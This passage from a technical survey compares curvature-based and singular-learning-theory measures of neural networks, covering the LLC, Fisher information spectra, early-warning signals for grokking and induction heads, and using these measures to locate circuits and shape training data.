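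Rescaling the weights can also change the trace without changing $\lambda$. In the network $abx$, with unit-variance inputs, unit noise and correct output $x$, the solutions $a = b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$ compute the same function. The trace is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second, while $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at both. With $n\beta = \gamma$, as in the regression experiment, the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is 0.33 at the first and 0.495 at the second, so it also depends on the scale of the weights, but much less than the trace does.

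Cullen and colleagues list this dependence as a standard objection to curvature-based measures of flatness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reduces the problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. The trace then becomes $\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$, which is 2 for both solutions above. Comparing this version of the trace with the LLC would show how much of the disagreement comes from rescaling.

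The effective rank should be a fairer comparison than the trace, because it also counts directions. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses the Hessian's rank to measure local complexity and notes that it is closely related to the FIM's rank at a global minimum. Wang and colleagues found their rank estimates inconclusive. In one version they counted eigenvalues above 500, while their LLC estimate gives a direction half its full weight at a curvature of about 6.7. In the example with 1,001 directions, the count above 500 would be 1 before and after the change.

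They couldn't simply lower the threshold, because their method replaces the sharp cutoff with a polynomial of degree 100 that has to cover every eigenvalue from −1,000 to 6,000. Over that range, the polynomial blurs the cutoff by roughly 100 or more. In a second version, they set the threshold at 7% of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint, so the meaning of the count changed during training. Both versions used only three data samples and one random vector.

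Sampling error probably doesn't explain the long opposite trends in the regression model. Repeated LLC estimates had an average standard deviation of only 4.2, although that figure would not reveal a systematic bias in the sampler. But Wang and colleagues' Hessian curves for computer code were very noisy, and some earlier runs were less noisy despite using less compute, which suggests a problem with the method.

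Higher-order flatness may still contribute. Hoogland and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite sensitivity to it as an advantage of the LLC, but neither comparison isolates its effect. Isolating it would require a soft count of the eigenvalues at the same $\gamma/(n\beta)$, to see how much of $\hat\lambda$ the count leaves unexplained. The same research community developed the LLC estimator and made both comparisons, and it tuned the settings for the LLC more carefully than those for the rank.

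### Changes in a model's output

One can also look for transitions in a language model's outputs, without examining its loss landscape. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method for this from physics. For each point in training, the method compares the model's average output distribution over several checkpoints before that point with the average over several after it. A peak in the difference marks a transition. The paper's preferred measure of this difference is 0 if the outputs from the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart.

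If only one checkpoint on each side is used and the two are close together, the difference is proportional to the Fisher information about training time. By the chain rule, this equals

$$\dot w^\top I(w)\,\dot w,$$

where $\dot w$ is the velocity of the weights and $I(w)$ is the FIM for the text the model generates. The method therefore measures the FIM only along the path that training takes. Fast movement in a sloppy direction hardly registers, while slow movement in a stiff one can produce a peak. The trace, by contrast, adds up all directions, including those in which the network isn't moving.

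Arnold and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than the transformers in the LLC studies. Some rapid changes in the weights coincided with transitions in the models' output for many prompts. Other transitions came at different times for different prompts, which suggests the models learned different behaviours at different times.

A peak does not always mean that a model has gained a new ability. When Arnold and colleagues varied a number in the prompt instead of the training step, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer represents numbers below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two. The method also requires checkpoints from after a transition, so it can only confirm a change in training once it has happened.

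### Early warnings and false alarms

Much of the recent work on curvature as a warning signal is about grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. If the steps use gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ from different batches, with Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$ and step size $\eta$, swapping the steps changes the result by approximately $\eta^2(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$. The size of this difference, called the commutator defect, is zero where the loss has no curvature.

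In networks learning modular arithmetic, the defect rose before the network generalised. In one run on subtraction modulo 97, it began to rise at step 2,000 and the network generalised at step 3,600. With much slower training, the lead was about 400,000 steps. But the defect also rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level in control runs that never generalised.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) applies the same signal to two language-like tasks. It dates the onset to the first step when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed threshold of 20. The controls in the arithmetic study would have met the first condition, so only the second could have prevented false alarms there.

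*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both error rates for a different spectral alarm. The alarm went off in 80% of the runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426), and in half of the runs that did not. At those rates, 62% of alarms are correct if half of all runs grok, but only 15% are correct if one in ten does.

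Sudden changes in curvature can also come from the optimiser. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable along any direction with curvature above $2/\eta$, so the learning rate affects how large the top eigenvalue can get. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) tracked several curvature measures in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two stayed nearly constant early in training and then jumped to the stability threshold. With smaller batches, all the measures rose gradually. A jump in curvature may therefore be due more to the batch size or learning rate than to a new ability.

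Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested warning signals more strictly. In 466 grokking runs, a spectral probe that needed no labels gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it had mostly detected the experimenter's changes to training rather than the approach of grokking. Weight size worked as a signal in ordinary runs but gave no lead when Howe changed the training method in ways that held it fixed.

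Howe had more success with induction heads. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed and raised an alarm when a previous-token head formed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy repeated text, and the order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The best rule based on the loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. With the alarm rule fixed in advance, the predicted interval was correct for all ten new runs with a wider network and nine of ten with a different artificial language.

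The alarm failed in a language where previous-token heads were useful for another reason, going off in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time removed these false alarms. The study covers only small models and one ability whose mechanism was already known, but it shows that advance warning is possible and that a good correlation alone doesn't prove a measure provides it.

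### An experiment to compare the two detectors

None of these studies tests whether the slope of a sloppy spectrum predicts new abilities earlier or more reliably than the LLC does. Howe's transformers would be a good place to start, because they take little compute to train and the time at which they learn to copy is well defined. Public Pythia checkpoints would not work, because Howe found that all five Pythia model suites he examined acquired induction at about the same point, which leaves almost no variation to predict.

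The experiment would need at least 30 runs that learn to copy and a larger number that can't. Of the runs that can't, some should train on text without repetition, some should have only one layer, and some should use the language on which the previous-token alarm gave a false alarm. The runs that can't learn to copy are essential because the LLC and the spectrum respond to anything a network learns. Both might change as much when a model learns common word pairs as when it is about to learn induction.

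The number of such runs needed depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms. Howe's corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs, but the true rate could still be almost 9% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm.

In Howe's main set, the models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000 would be enough to measure a lead of several hundred steps. At each checkpoint, one would estimate $\hat\lambda$ with $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta$ equal to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which puts the threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ at curvatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. One would also estimate the FIM's spectrum from several thousand gradients and count how many eigenvalues fall within each factor of ten over the same range. The slope of the log-spectrum is the change in the logarithm of the eigenvalue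 from one rank to the next.

The same data could show why the measures differ. Putting the Hessian's eigenvalues into the earlier formula for quadratic losses gives a predicted $\hat\lambda$ at each resolution. Running the sampler on the quadratic approximation to the loss, including the slope at the checkpoint, would test its accuracy, because the exact answer for that approximation is known. If the sampler is accurate there but gives a different value on the real loss, the difference comes from higher-order terms. This check fails if any curvature is below $-\gamma/(n\beta)$, because the tether is then too weak to keep the chain near the checkpoint, so some checkpoints would need a larger $\gamma$.

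The simplest baseline is to predict the median step from earlier runs for every run. This would be hard to beat in Howe's main set, where the latest run took only 1.3 times as many steps to learn to copy as the earliest. Some runs should therefore use other learning rates and batch sizes, which change the timing more. The other baselines would be the slope of the loss, the size of the weights, the Hessian trace, the top eigenvalue and Howe's previous-token alarm, which has an advantage because it uses knowledge of the mechanism.

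Researchers would set each detector's threshold on earlier runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms. On new runs, they would report misses, false alarms, the median lead time, and how well the alarm times predict the order in which the runs learn to copy. Each detector should use only checkpoints saved by the time it raises its alarm, so curves can't be smoothed with later values. If the eigenvalue count gives as much warning as $\hat\lambda$ at the same resolution, higher-order flatness adds nothing to the forecast, and the choice between the two would depend on how much compute each takes.

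## Can either view locate structure inside a network?

Both views have located known structure in small systems. Sloppy-model methods find combinations of parameters, which biologists can sometimes turn into a simpler mechanism. Methods based on singular learning theory usually start from parts that researchers have chosen in advance, such as attention heads, and measure each one separately. A single $\lambda$ for the whole network cannot locate structure, because it measures only how much degeneracy the network has.

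### Following a sloppy direction to the edge

The manifold boundary approximation method simplifies a model one parameter at a time by moving to an edge of its manifold. Paré, Grimsman and colleagues (2019), in *Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework*, set it out in five steps:

1. Compute the FIM at the fitted parameters and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
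2. Set off in that direction and follow a geodesic until it approaches an edge of the manifold.
3. See which parameters are heading for zero or infinity, and take that limit in the equations. This leaves one parameter fewer.
4. Refit the remaining parameters to the behaviour of the original model.
5. Repeat until the simplified model is no longer accurate enough.

Their example is an enzyme reaction that uses up a substance with concentration $x$:

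$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\rho_1 x}{\rho_2 + x}, \qquad x(0) = 1.$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the fastest possible rate, and $\rho_2$ is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half that rate. Suppose the fitted values are $\rho_1 = \rho_2 = 10$. Solving the equation shows that half the substance is gone at time $(\rho_2 \ln 2 + 0.5)/\rho_1$, which is 0.743. If we raise both parameters to 100, this time only falls to 0.698, and if we let them go to infinity together, it falls to 0.693. Raising both together is therefore the sloppy direction, and it leads to an edge where only the ratio $k = \rho_1/\rho_2$ matters:

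$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx.$$

Refitting then corrects for the move to the edge. With $k = 0.933$, the simpler model has the same half-time as the original, and the time it takes for the concentration to fall to a quarter is within 2% of the original's. The manifold has another edge at $\rho_2 = 0$, where the reaction runs at the constant rate $\rho_1$. Biochemists already use both limits, the first for low concentrations and the second for high ones.

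In larger models, the limit is hard to guess from the starting point because the sloppiest eigenvector mixes many parameters. Transtrum and colleagues show that the mixture gradually changes along the geodesic until only a few parameters dominate. According to *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015), the limit becomes recognisable when the smallest eigenvalue has fallen far below the next smallest. *A CRISP approach to QSP* (2025), which applies the method to models used in drug development, lists some typical limits, such as a very fast reaction reaching equilibrium or a very slow one switching off.

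The method reduced the growth-factor model described earlier from 48 parameters to 12 and left six differential equations. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is no longer sloppy. One of its parameters is a product of four original parameters divided by a product of three others, so a biologist can trace it back to particular reactions. Transtrum and colleagues note that the method explores only the part of the manifold near one corner, so it finds only one of many possible simplifications.

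### Obstacles in large networks

The geodesic is the first obstacle. With unit measurement noise, its equation is

$$\ddot\theta = -I(\theta)^{-1} J^{\top} a,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters, $a$ is the second derivative of the predictions along the direction of travel, and dots denote derivatives along the path. The inverse of the FIM does not exist if any eigenvalue is zero, and the ReLU rescaling alone guarantees many zeros. Sun and Nielsen point out that distance is undefined along a path where the FIM is degenerate. One could add a small number to every eigenvalue, but the path might then depend on that number.

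The method is also hard to apply to large networks. It starts from the smallest eigenvalue, which can't be identified from the approximate FIM that Bauer and colleagues computed for their 270,000-parameter classifier. Halving that network by removing one parameter at a time would also take 135,000 rounds, each with some retraining.

*Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) adds that the manifold must have a hierarchy of faces, edges and corners. For a classifier large enough to fit any labels, the edges are mostly places where some predicted probability reaches zero or one. Following a geodesic to the nearest edge might only make the network more confident about a few images and not reveal a simpler mechanism.

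### Directions are not components

Bauer and colleagues found that sloppy directions generally don't line up with a system's physical components. In their model retina, the parameters are the positions of 1,141 light receptors. The eigenvectors are waves of displacement across the whole array, so none of them describes moving a single receptor. Another example is a sloppy network of genes that guides the development of fly embryos. Its sloppiness doesn't mean that a gene is dispensable, even if every other parameter can readjust to compensate for losing it.

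By the same reasoning, a neural network with thousands of sloppy directions may have no attention head that researchers can safely delete. Most changes to a head's weights could be harmless while a few stiff combinations of those weights are essential. To locate structure, researchers therefore have to either describe the network in better coordinates or measure each component separately.

### An early attempt at better coordinates

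Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the first approach. They argued that degeneracy hides a network's structure, because many of the numbers inside the network have no effect on what it computes. They identified three sources:

- **Activations that depend on each other.** If one neuron's output is always twice another's, the next layer can rely more on one and less on the other without changing the result.
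- **Gradients that depend on each other.** The same trade-off is possible when changes to two neurons always affect the final output in proportion.
- **ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs.** Such neurons act together as a linear layer, so a network can mix them and undo the mixing afterwards.

The ordinary LLC was not quite suited to measuring this. It describes the limit of infinite data, requires a minimum, and can count two different functions as equivalent if they have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original one. The original network is automatically a minimum of this loss. They also kept the tolerance $\epsilon$ finite and defined the effective parameter count as

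$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

Their interaction basis is a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations that removes the first two kinds of degeneracy but not the third. They hoped that features in these coordinates would interact with fewer others and so be easier to interpret. A companion paper from 2024, *The Local Interaction Basis*, reported sparser interactions than principal component analysis gives in networks trained on modular addition and small photographs, but no substantial improvement in language models.

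### Measuring one attention head at a time

The refined LLC of Wang and colleagues freezes every weight outside a chosen component and applies the usual volume definition to the component's own weights. SGLD estimates it by moving only those weights. The loss can also be computed on a different dataset, such as computer code, to measure how tightly that kind of data constrains the component.

The team followed the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched what the heads do. One group contained heads that attend to the previous token, and another contained induction heads. The largest type, "multigram" heads, memorised common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, heads that follow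 simple rules had lower values than heads that had memorised more sequences. The values at the end of training were not enough on their own to sort the heads confidently.

Wang and colleagues used some of these findings to make predictions, which they then tested by intervention. For example, the two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code, so they predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated the head, replacing its output with zero or an average value. This did the most harm to the network's predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

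The curves also suggested that some first-layer heads had stopped predicting simple sequences by themselves and had begun passing information to second-layer heads. To test this, the team disrupted only the signal from those first-layer heads to one second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, this disruption clearly raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on brackets that weren't nested.

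Wang and colleagues also computed the Hessian trace for each head. It separated some of the first-layer groups, but in the second layer one induction head had a trace much like those of the multigram heads. Ordinary curvature therefore recovered part of the same structure, though less clearly.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extend the refined LLC from one value per head to one for each head and each token. They consider what would happen if the training data contained a small extra share $h$ of some other data. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in overall loss when only the weights of component $C$ move. Its susceptibility is

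$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi_C \rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the posterior and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the other data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality is the rule for posterior responses from the finite-data section, and it means that nobody has to retrain the network. One samples weights near the checkpoint and measures how the two quantities vary together. If the other data consists of a single token in its context, the result is a per-token susceptibility.

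The sign of a susceptibility is informative once the average for each head has been subtracted. If disturbances to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a particular token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and Baker and colleagues infer that the head helps to predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

They computed these values for the same two-layer language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly reflected where words begin and end. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

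The second pattern separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from all the others. Among the tokens, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. It explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs the team examined. A third pattern partly matched the heads that close brackets.

The evidence for these matches comes from labels that Wang and colleagues had assigned with the help of ablations. When Baker and colleagues compared the per-token susceptibilities directly with the change in loss after ablation, they found very little correlation. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. The low correlation also means that a large susceptibility is a poor guide to how much removing the head would increase the loss.

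### The loss kernel

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses similar sampling to compare inputs instead of components. Its kernel is the covariance between the losses on each pair of examples, which is the influence measure of Lee and colleagues with the sign reversed.

This covariance has a simple link to the sloppy-model view. If the overall loss is quadratic and the losses on examples $z$ and $z'$ are roughly linear, with gradients $g$ and $g'$, then

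$$K(z, z') \approx g^{\top}\,(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,g',$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A direction whose curvature is 99 times the threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ gets 1% of the weight of a completely flat one. The kernel therefore compares examples mainly by how their losses change along the sloppy directions.

The first test used a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated 10,000 examples into one cluster for each task, plus a small one for the trivial case of dividing zero. Covariances between the two tasks were near zero, as the theory predicts when separate mechanisms handle the tasks. But the tasks used different input symbols, so some of their weights were separate by design. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that the two tasks' mechanisms are independent.

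They then applied the kernel to the image classifier Inception-v1, using 10,000 photographs. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed their own groups. This arrangement resembled WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts that the image labels come from. The network was trained on those labels, so the match shows that the kernel detects what the network learned, but it doesn't show which weights are responsible.

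### From structure back to data

*Programs as Singularities* (2025) proposes that the posterior reflects the internal structure of a model's computation as well as the quality of its predictions. *Patterning* builds on this hypothesis and uses susceptibilities in reverse to choose training data that will produce a desired structure.

If $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the data changes the measured quantities by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, leaving out a constant factor. The smallest change in the data that produces a chosen $d\mu$ is then

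$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. It divides each pattern by its strength, so it can greatly amplify errors in weak patterns.

In the first experiment, the team retrained the small language model while giving more or less weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit. They trained four models at each weighting. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. Weights of two and four made them form sooner, and models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, while ordinary ones usually had one. This confirms the link between the tokens and the circuit. However, the tokens were mostly repetitions of rare sequences, so someone who already knew what induction heads do could have chosen them without susceptibilities.

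In the second experiment, a small transformer had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training set left out sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of parenthesis. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because checking the nesting gives a score close to 1 and counting gives a score close to 0.

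Theory suggests that raising the LLC of one solution makes training favour the other. The team measured how each training example affects the LLC of both solutions, which gives two lists of susceptibilities, $\chi^{N}$ for nesting and $\chi^{E}$ for counting. If the lists are uncorrelated and of equal size, the best way to promote nesting is to weight examples in proportion to $\chi^{E} - \chi^{N}$. The team found two types of example for which this difference is large, generated more of each, and trained 100 networks on each new dataset.

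| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | raise the LLC of nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | raise the LLC of counting | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the networks towards the intended rule, and with almost-nested sequences all 100 networks learned to count. The susceptibilities were good at finding influential examples, but they predicted the effect on the LLC correctly only for the almost-nested sequences. The paper suggests that, for the almost-equal sequences, the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

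### A test on a known circuit in a larger model

These methods differ in what they return and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it returns | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold boundary approximation | a simpler model with combined parameters | compared its fit and predictions with the full model's |
| Refined LLC | a score for each component and dataset | ablated heads and disrupted signals between them |
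| Susceptibilities | a score for each component and token, grouped into patterns | used labels from earlier ablations; later retrained networks |
| Loss kernel | similarities between inputs, which form clusters | compared clusters with task labels and WordNet |
| Patterning | new weights for training examples | retrained networks |

The interventions on neural networks in this table all used very small models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a stricter test on the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B. They first used interventions alone to find a circuit that completes nested brackets. It consisted of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs (the layers of neurons between the heads). Removing the circuit's record of which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing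 an equal amount of random information had almost no effect.

Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry of every component at 154 training checkpoints. SGLD at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. They therefore kept their samples in a small region where the predictions barely changed. They measured loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which resembles the behavioral loss.

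Within that region, the two views gave nearly the same numbers. With the ratio $n\beta/\gamma$ at 10,000, terms beyond the quadratic typically changed the estimated LLC by 0.03%, so the estimate was effectively a soft count of FIM eigenvalues. The spectrum had no gap, and the count kept rising as roughly the 0.6th power of the resolution, much faster than the logarithmic growth that an evenly spaced sloppy spectrum would produce.

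At the final checkpoint, the components' ranking by estimated LLC agreed fairly well with their ranking by ablation effect (correlation 0.64). During training, changes in a component's FIM trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when the researchers replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared.

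The high-resolution LLC estimate was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growth of the circuit. Changes in the estimate had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important along directions that the data already constrained, and those directions could add little more to the estimate.

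A third measure, the Fisher information for a single number that scales a component's whole output, did much better. Changes in this measure correlated at 0.97 with changes in ablation effect. The high correlation isn't very surprising, because ablation sets the same number to zero. The measure amounts to a very small ablation, but it doesn't require researchers to choose what to replace the output with.

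All of these scores can miss components whose functions overlap. The eight heads in the first layer are an example, since removing any one of them has little effect but removing all eight has a large one. During training, the sum of their FIM traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). A measure of how pairs of components interact correlated only weakly with the extra effect of removing both (about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs).

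The results also depend on the artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the final LLC estimates and ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Ji and colleagues did not identify the circuit on natural text, so they can't tell whether the geometry fails to locate it there or the model uses different components.
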